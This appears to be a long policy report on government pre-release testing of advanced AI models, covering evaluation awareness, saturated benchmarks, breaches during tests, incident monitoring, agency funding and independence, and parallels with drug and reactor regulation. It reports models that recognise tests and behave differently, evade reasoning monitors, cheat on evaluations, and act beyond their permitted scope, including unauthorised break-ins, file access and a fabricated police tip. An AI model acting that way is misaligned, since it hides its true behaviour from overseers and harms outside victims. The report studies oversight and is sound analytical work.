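AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September result. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. Such signs are hard to remove. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

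A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 60 per cent of tests and follows its instructions in all of those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 2 per cent. If the model recognised every test, they would measure zero, and running more tests would make them more confident in that wrong result.

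A model that believes it is in a simulation might also behave worse, since breaking into a simulated company hurts nobody. The break-ins by Anthropic's models may be an example. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, says that the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents in its July test believed that their targets were fictional.

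A more realistic test would reduce the problem, but the easiest way to make a test realistic is to connect it to the real internet, which is how the July agents reached real people. Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately. That was much safer, but it may have given the models another clue that they were being tested.

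The problem seems to be growing. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reports that in some tests the newer model is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so testers cannot fully rely on that reasoning to tell whether the model has recognised an evaluation.

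### Tests that models have outgrown

When a model solves every task in a test suite, testers can't tell how much more it could do. AISI measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Only six tasks in its suite of narrow cyber problems take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task, a low limit that artificially reduces scores. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

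Test scores are also hard to interpret because a model can get the right answer by a route the testers did not intend. METR, a research non-profit, estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if such shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. If a law put extra duties on models with a time horizon above 100 hours, whether those duties applied to Sol would depend on the scoring rule. AISI also found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

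Evaluators take longer to build harder tests than models take to solve them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break Zero Energy, but two did the first time AISI tested them. Both had perfect scores, so they differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, almost three times as long as its successor's.

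How much this matters depends on what the regulator has to decide. If the rule requires special safeguards for any model that can take over a hardened network, a perfect score on Zero Energy is nearly all the evidence the regulator needs. But if the regulator wants to know whether M is more dangerous than the model already on sale, the test cannot show this when both have perfect scores.

### Short access and later changes

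AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days is far less than the 30 that the US executive order allows. AISI could run many copies at once, but it could not shorten each run. If M worked as slowly as GPT-6 Astra, testers would have time for only two runs of median length in a row, so a tester who noticed odd behaviour in the first could do only one follow-up experiment.

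Testing an earlier version would give testers more time, but the developer could then change the model before release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name and got rather different results. Safeguards also change, as when OpenAI adjusted which requests the GPT-6.2 models would refuse after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. When AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This was a fair point about the danger to the public, but it also means that the published results describe a version that the public cannot buy.

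Users also change models after release, by connecting them to new tools or, if they have the weights, by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on extra data. One safeguard for an open-weight biology model is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. AISI found in October that this worked on protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A regulator that tested only the original model would therefore approve a safeguard that a competent user might be able to undo.

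### Whether a government test has changed a release

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Narayan said in December 2025 that AISI finds and fixes vulnerabilities before models are in wide use. The claim is plausible but general, and there seems to be no public case of a government test leading a developer to delay or cancel a release.

GPT-6 Astra is the most informative case. AISI tested it before release and saw it attack targets outside the permitted scope, yet OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. The decision was defensible, because the attacks happened with the classifiers off and OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block them. The earlier warning about Astra came from OpenAI itself, whose *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude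 in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the suspended launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the same kind of behaviour, but offers no evidence that a government test caused the suspension.

Companies have also launched models with similar test results in different ways. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but had a very different launch.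 The companies' own policies seem to have influenced the launches more than the scores did.

When the US government took models off the market in June, it acted on a finding from Amazon rather than from its own testers. Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a release, so this does not show that the government tests were poor.

The clearest effect so far has been on people who defend computer systems. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He expected open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027. But he gave this advice about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. An institute with a month's access could have warned at least the operators of essential services before the release.

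### Breaches that began inside tests

Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar. About half affected somebody outside the company. Besides the breach at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. A malicious software package from an Anthropic test ran on the systems of a security company and 14 others, and one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. The executive counts more than 80 cases, though his company sells security services and could benefit from a high number.

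A law that required more testing would lead to more runs, often with the safeguards off, in which something could go wrong. If one run in 10,000 led to a breach, 299 runs would carry about a 3 per cent chance of at least one breach. Governments that require tests therefore also need rules for containing them.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI "control incidents". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define these as cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A "near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The practices apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment" ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST,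 NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

A developer that followed the practices would assume that M will find any gap in its test environment. It would let M reach only a short list of approved sites, through a gateway that staff monitor, and would plant decoys to detect any agent that went outside its limits. It would keep the logs where M could not alter them. If M broke out, the developer would shut down that run, pause similar agents, preserve the evidence and tell anyone whose systems M had entered. Before restarting, it might replay what M had done to check that the new controls would have caught it.

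AISI's July test would have fallen short of several of these practices. The institute had left internet access open by default and had no system for monitoring the test live. It learned of the problem three days after the first unsanctioned action, when its general security system detected data leaving through an anonymity network. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour, and has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

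The definition leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, because the practices treat a hijacked agent's actions as instructed. The practices also do little to help victims such as Hugging Face, which were not testing an agent when one reached them. Reporting control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI is voluntary unless another law requires it. National Law Review still expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give companies a reason to follow them even without a penalty.

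### What monitoring after release adds

Once M is in general use, its developer can see failures too rare for any tester to find. If M carried out 10 million tasks a day and failed as often as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, it would have about 6,300 serious failures every day. Monitoring also covers the tools and instructions people actually use, and real work gives a model less evidence that it is being tested.

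Somebody still has to notice the failures. Suppose an automated monitor catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. It would raise about 5,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, and the developer would need a large staff or a second automated filter to tell them apart. Even serious incidents have gone unreported or unnoticed for more than two months. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, and Anthropic did not notice its model's false police tip for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

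More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concern that ordinary security software, which monitors networks and user accounts, may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same request. NIST plans to update its incident response guidance and examine how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

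A regulator without access to developers' logs has to rely on what companies and journalists disclose. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that collects such disclosures. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (OECD, 2026), a typical entry, is an AI-generated summary of a news article about a product launch. A database like this can show which kinds of problem get attention, but not how often they happen. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no logs that either the developer or a regulator could see.

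Monitoring after release can improve later tests, though it cannot prevent the first serious failure. AISI built its September simulation around what had gone wrong in July, and found that Astra would do something similar. It thinks testers could use this method on a much larger scale, but says nobody yet has a good way to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer could use one company's accident to design a test for all the others' models, which no company could do with only its own logs.

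## Whether governments have the staff, money, access and independence

To review an advanced AI model properly, a government needs researchers who can draw out everything the model can do, and specialists, some with security clearance, who can judge the results. It also needs computing power, machines approved for classified work, and tests the developer has never seen. It must have access to the model with the safeguards off, preferably as a legal right. And it needs funding it can count on for several years, because a good test can take months to build.

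No public body described so far has all four of staff, money, access and independence. AISI has money and staff but no legal right to test models. The EU's AI Office has that right but, according to Lawfare, too few staff. CAISI, the American centre, has little money and no legal right to test models, although most of the leading developers are in the United States. According to Transformer, CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

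### Money, staff and pay

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives CAISSI's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISSI's. Both can be right, because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. A new fiscal year began in October 2026, so CAISSI's current allocation is probably $10 million.

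The British figures in the table come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*. The American pay figure comes from IFP, a think tank in Washington.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of AISI's total |
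| Pay for technical staff | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale |

AISI's top salary is £145,000, or about $189,000 at the same exchange rate, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". That is close to CAISI's top salary, so AISI's advantage is mainly in how many people it can hire. Neither government can match the developers' pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

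IFP estimates that a technical employee on a salary of $195,000 costs the government about $350,000 a year, or about $450,000 with other overheads, outside contracts and computing included. At that rate, $10 million pays for only 22 people. The centre may have more, because it borrows staff from other agencies, but they have to test American and Chinese models, write standards and advise the rest of the government.

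IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that $84 million would cover all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so the share of its government budget that Britain spends on testing is not much help in judging what the United States should spend. Matching that share would take $850 million.

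Even the $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which frees the engineers who built it for other work. But AISI's Zero Energy network, which took five months to build, did not last beyond its first tests. A centre whose tests last such a short time has to keep the engineers who build them.

Computing is a smaller problem. IFP's formula leaves nearly $6 million for it in the larger budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the money would cover more than 30,000 runs. AISI has priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion. Khan, who wrote the critique of OpenAI's plan, also considers ordinary evaluation runs fairly cheap, and expects the main limits to be shortages of expert staff and classified computing. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow classified testing,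 but Khan worries that other agencies have no settled way to pass secret data to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and whose staff would need clearances to receive it.

The centre is unlikely to get much more money before the new year. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap law is funding federal agencies, largely at 2026 levels, until 11 December. The president requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, but IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it. Even if the bill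 becomes law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The administration could find some of the money itself. NIST's laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70 per cent of it. The $16 million expansion in the president's request would take about 2 per cent of that portion, leaving less for other laboratory work.

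CISA, another agency with a role in testing, helped write the secret benchmark under Executive Order 14409. But the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. IFP reports that CISA, which is supposed to protect critical infrastructure, also still lacked access to Mythos several weeks after its release.

### When many models arrive at once

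Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and each review takes 30 days. The average number of reviews open at any time is the number of models per year multiplied by the length of a review in years:

24 × 30/365 ≈ 2

Suppose also that each review takes a team of six the full 30 days. A centre with three teams could then complete 36 reviews a year, 50% more than it needs.

However, releases are unevenly spaced. Eight prominent models came out in September 2026: Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. If each had undergone a 30-day review before release, all eight reviews would have been open on 1 September, when the first was ending and the last had just begun.

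Three teams could not have started a fourth review before 1 September, so it would have ended in October at the earliest, after the planned release of all eight models. OpenAI's plan lets a developer release a model if the government doesn't finish reviewing it in time, so five of the eight could have been released without a finished review. A single 30-day extension, as in the Gottheimer bill, would have given the teams time to review three of those five.

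The executive order's threshold is classified, so we don't know how many of the eight would have needed a review. The figure of 24 a year is a guess, and it could double if a rule required a new review after every substantial change. But the clustering is probably not due to chance, because if 24 releases fell at random over a year, eight or more reviews would be open on only about one day in a thousand. Companies seem to hurry to respond to each other's launches, so a regulator should plan for busy months.

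The simple solution is to hire eight teams, or 48 people. They would cost about $22 million at IFP's rates, which is most of the president's $27 million request. On average, only two teams would be reviewing a model at any time. The other six could usefully build new tests and study incidents, but a finance ministry might still consider the money wasted.

A centre could save staff time by reviewing most models quickly. Suppose ten days of automated tests cleared six of the eight models, and the other two needed 20 more days each. The work would fall from 240 team-days to 120, which is less than the 180 or so that three teams have in two months. But automated tests mostly detect known dangers. AISI was not looking for deception when it caught agents deceiving people online, and a centre rushing through eight models might not follow up a surprise like that.

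The centre could also borrow specialists for the busy months. IFP mentions temporary staff loans from other agencies, and contracts under which those agencies pay the centre for evaluations, but thinks these measures would not be enough even for its minimal version of the centre.

### Who controls the American centre

Three people have led the centre since April 2026. The White House forced out the first, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST,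 then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. A developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would reasonably want to know who will be running the centre.

The White House has also limited what the centre can publish. In May the Commerce Department took down the web page announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Hindustan Times' sources say White House officials ordered the removal while finishing the executive order. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect.

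That reason should no longer apply, because the agencies finished the framework by 1 August. Yet the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre has still published some work, including its draft guidance on uplift studies in November, and NDTV mentions a published assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released only in June. But the public has lost its main official source on how leading models perform in American government tests.

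The centre's staff now seem to answer partly to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two unnamed former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change or an additional one, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

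Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Officials could also do so to punish a company. Suppose the centre found that M, from a company the president favoured, was more dangerous than a rival from a company he was fighting. Staff who reported to his aides would have a reason to soften the finding, and would have seen one director lose his job within a week. Nobody has shown that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to find out because they cannot read the assessments.

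### The case for closeness and secrecy

Testing is useful only if decision-makers use the results, and the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the June shutdown. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the officials who make AI policy. The Associated Press reported that some people also expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

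Closeness to political leaders need not stop an evaluator from publishing unwelcome results. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AISI, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer considers AISI more influential within its government than the American centre is. Yet AISI still publishes unwelcome results, including a report on how its own tests went wrong. Such closeness is more worrying in America because the White House has also removed a director and stopped reports. A British minister could probably stop AISI's reports too, since AISI is part of a government department.

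There are some good arguments for secrecy too. If the centre announced that M could break into a common type of hospital software before the manufacturer had fixed it, attackers would know where to look. Developers would also hesitate to share unreleased models if rivals could read the results. Test questions also have to stay secret to remain useful, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST relies on exclusive data for its new testing platform. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret and delay some results, but much weaker reasons to withhold the whole report once the manufacturer has fixed the software and M is on sale.

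Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose the NSA has 40 secret tasks, and the order covers any model that completes at least 30. M can do 32 of them, but a scoring error marks eight of its correct answers wrong, so it scores 24 and the order doesn't cover it. Only the agency's staff could notice the error, which is why the Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting the standard and applying it. By contrast, the public knows about the router error in AISI's Zero Energy network because AISI published its results.

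Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises giving the work to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and argues that the agency's secrecy undermines trust in the United States and abroad. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it might want to use some of the capabilities it is judging. But that work also teaches its staff to recognise dangerous hacking tools. Moving the tests to a less experienced agency would lose this expertise, while adding an outside check on the NSA's verdicts would keep it.

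So far, outsiders have not managed to force disclosure through the courts. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

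### Paying for reviews with industry money

Developers could pay for the tests through a fee, as drug companies do for the review of new medicines. IFP's $84 million, spread over 24 reviews a year, comes to $3.5 million per review. The invented figures used earlier put the cost of delay at $10 million a day, so a developer would gain from paying the fee if the extra staff shortened its review by even half a day.

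A charge for each review would be a heavy expense for a small developer, and the centre's income would fall in a year with few reviews even though it still had to keep its staff. An annual levy based on developers' revenue would provide steadier income. Either kind of payment is safer than a voluntary one, because a company that dislikes a finding cannot withhold the money.

IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a NIST Foundation to accept money from companies and philanthropies. IFP wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships while Congress funds the core work. That division seems right, because if the reviews themselves depended on gifts, M's developer could give generously in the year before its review and stop giving after a harsh report.

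### Borrowed staff and research centres

Kratsios wants talented people to come into government for "tours of duty". These could be secondments, with people working for the centre for a year or two before returning to their employers. AISI already takes some staff this way. Secondments bring in people with current knowledge whom the government could not afford to hire permanently, but these evaluators may have worked last year for the developer whose model they are testing, and may hope to work there next year.

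Khan thinks this revolving door is close to unavoidable because the necessary expertise barely exists outside the leading companies. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job with a company. The rules also have to prevent an engineer on loan from one developer from testing a competitor's model, since she would learn its secrets. There are only about five frontier developers, so she might be unable to test most of the models that matter, but she could still build tests or work on open-weight models.

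The case of Collin Burns shows a separate problem with recruitment. If people can lose a job at the centre for having worked at a particular company, the centre will find it hard to recruit from that company. A published rule barring former Anthropic employees from reviewing Anthropic's models would deal with the conflict of interest without excluding them from the centre.

OpenAI suggests giving the centre the faster hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor programme. Khan notes that these powers would help the centre make offers quickly but would not close the pay gap with industry.

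Federally funded research centres, which are independent organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, are one way around the pay gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new one for the Commerce Department and argues that it could compete with industry for staff. For assessments under the executive order, the Federation suggests using existing centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and technical staff.

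Because their agreements restrict outside work, these centres depend on the government rather than on the developers they would assess. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, the NSA belongs to that department, and the Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A laboratory that found a serious error in the NSA's benchmark would have to report it to an important client. The arrangement should still catch more honest mistakes than the present one, but it offers little protection against political pressure. It would help if the laboratory sent its report to Congress at the same time.

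### Protecting the centre by law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre or take away its work, and Transformer suggests that this stability might help it recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth and a warning about M could conflict with that. But moving the centre would not protect its director, since the president also controls the Energy Department.

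A fixed term of perhaps five years would offer that protection only if the president could not dismiss the director early. American courts have been wary of laws that shield the heads of executive agencies from dismissal, so they might strike down a ban on early dismissal. A weaker rule would require the president to give Congress written reasons for dismissing the director. The White House could still have dismissed Burns under that rule.

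Congress could also require the centre to publish its results. For example, the centre might have to publish a summary within 60 days of M's release and send the classified details to the relevant committees. Officials could ask for a longer delay if attackers could still exploit a flaw, but they would have to give a publication date.

A fixed duty to publish would also be fairer to developers than letting officials choose which reports to publish. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and officials hold back half of the bad reports and a tenth of the good ones. A model without a published report would then have a 56 per cent chance of having a serious fault. If officials held back a safe model's report for an unrelated reason, its developer would suffer and have no way to clear its name.

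The centre should publish its methods as well as its results. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so the centre has to consult them when it designs its tests. Khan accepts this but wants the public body to have the final say over the methods, with independent researchers checking them. Otherwise M's developer could help write a test that M was sure to pass, and the government would issue the result under its own name.

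## What the approval of medicines, medical devices and reactors shows

In the United States, new medicines, high-risk medical devices and nuclear reactors need a regulator's approval before anyone may use them. Regulators have made these decisions for decades, so researchers have been able to study some of their mistakes, including dangerous products they approved and useful ones they delayed. Supporters of prior approval for AI often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices.

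### Medicines

In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency had 60 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could start selling. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to prove that their drugs work. Since then companies have needed the agency's approval to sell a new drug. The Gottheimer bill, which would let a developer release a model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline, is closer to the 1938 law than to the current one.

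The company has to prove its case in stages. After laboratory and animal tests, a phase 1 trial gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tries it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand randomly assigned patients. FDA staff then examine the data and approve or reject the drug for a stated use.

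Trials of this size miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 people will have it. Companies therefore have to report serious side effects after approval, and the FDA can require new warnings or further trials. It can also withdraw a drug, but this can be slow. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

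Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and the FDA accepts deadlines in return. The fee for an application with clinical data was more than $4 million in 2025. The agency has six months to review priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Critics said the law made the FDA too dependent on the companies for money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), but the deadlines may have done more damage than the fees.

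In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. The US Food and Drug Administration was supposed to meet its review deadlines for nine drugs in ten, and risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it failed. Approvals showed no peak near the sixth month before the deadlines applied, but afterwards a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth.

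The researchers then looked at what happened after 337 drugs from the deadline years went on sale. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn, that second ratio would mean withdrawals of about 12 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline.

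Nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random, so the deadline may not have caused all of this. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline, although the comparison group included drugs that took longer still, and the study controlled for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. The researchers suspect that staff rush the last stage, when they settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. FDA officials disputed a related article that Carpenter published with two other colleagues in 2008.

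Delay also does harm, but the harm is harder to see because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier approval would have saved. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. The number also fell in Britain, where the rules had changed less, so the law probably explains only part of the fall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster approval under the fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

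Both this estimate and Carpenter's result could be right. Fees paid for more reviewers, which could speed up every review without making it worse, while the deadline harmed some decisions made just before it. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his co-authors on the 2008 article thought that fees without deadlines might have brought faster reviews with fewer safety problems. An AI agency should therefore not lose its budget for being late. Pressure to finish on time could be greater under the Gottheimer bill than at the FDA, because a model whose review ran late would go on sale, whereas a drug in that position stays off the market.

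### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Most Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence. Many Class II devices go through a faster procedure, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent can use a third route, called De Novo.

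Clearing a device because it resembles older ones avoids repeating trials that would teach nothing new, but small differences can add up. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal artificial hip from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, without requiring a clinical trial, because it resembled older hips. Metal debris from the joint damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients, and about one recipient in eight needed another operation within five years. The company recalled the hip in 2010, after surgeons had implanted roughly 93,000 worldwide across two versions of the design. National registries in Australia and Britain, which record hip operations and later replacements, had helped reveal the problem.

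An AI developer could make the same argument from similarity, saying that a new version of M needs no new tests because it has the same design and filters as the last one. But a small change in training can give a model an ability its predecessor lacked, and the reviewer would discover that ability only by testing the new version.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally licensed reactors in two steps. A company needs a construction permit before building and an operating licence before loading fuel. It can instead apply for a single combined licence for both steps, but must show before start-up that it built what the commission approved. Under either process, officials can object while a design is still relatively cheap to change.

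Reactor regulators also use numerical targets. In 1986 the commission set a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. In practice, engineers often aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. A hundred reactors that just met this target would have one such accident a century on average.

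To estimate the risk of a reactor accident, engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause one and multiply the probabilities in each sequence. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the backup fails one time in 20, that sequence causes an accident once in two million years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. It is also easy to assume wrongly that AI safeguards fail independently. If a filter misses one harmful request in 100 and a separate monitor misses one in 100, both would miss one in 10,000, unless the trick that gets a request past the filter also gets it past the monitor.

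The commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. They have free access, watch the work every day, and move on after some years so they do not grow too close to the staff. These inspectors are the nearest precedent for Hungary's proposal to put evaluators inside AI laboratories. Unlike the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, a resident inspector works for the government, and the company cannot end the arrangement.

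The industry pays for nearly all of this through annual fees and a charge of roughly $300 for each hour of review. A plant's owner cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, so the fees do not create the conflict of interest that private evaluators face. But applicants pay more when a review takes longer. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016 and waited until January 2023 for the final rule. It says that preparing the application cost more than $500 million. No American reactor accident is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, but some of the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal plants, whose smoke kills people. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The experience with drug deadlines suggests that approvals made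 just before that limit will deserve close scrutiny.

### AI that already needs permission

AI-enabled medical devices already need the FDA's permission in the United States. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the agency's September 2026 list has 1,614 of them. About three-quarters are for radiology, such as programs that look for bleeding in brain scans. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

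Of these devices, 1,553 came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and only 21 through premarket approval. So 96 per cent were cleared because they resembled a device already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for evidence on the devices authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Industry ran 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

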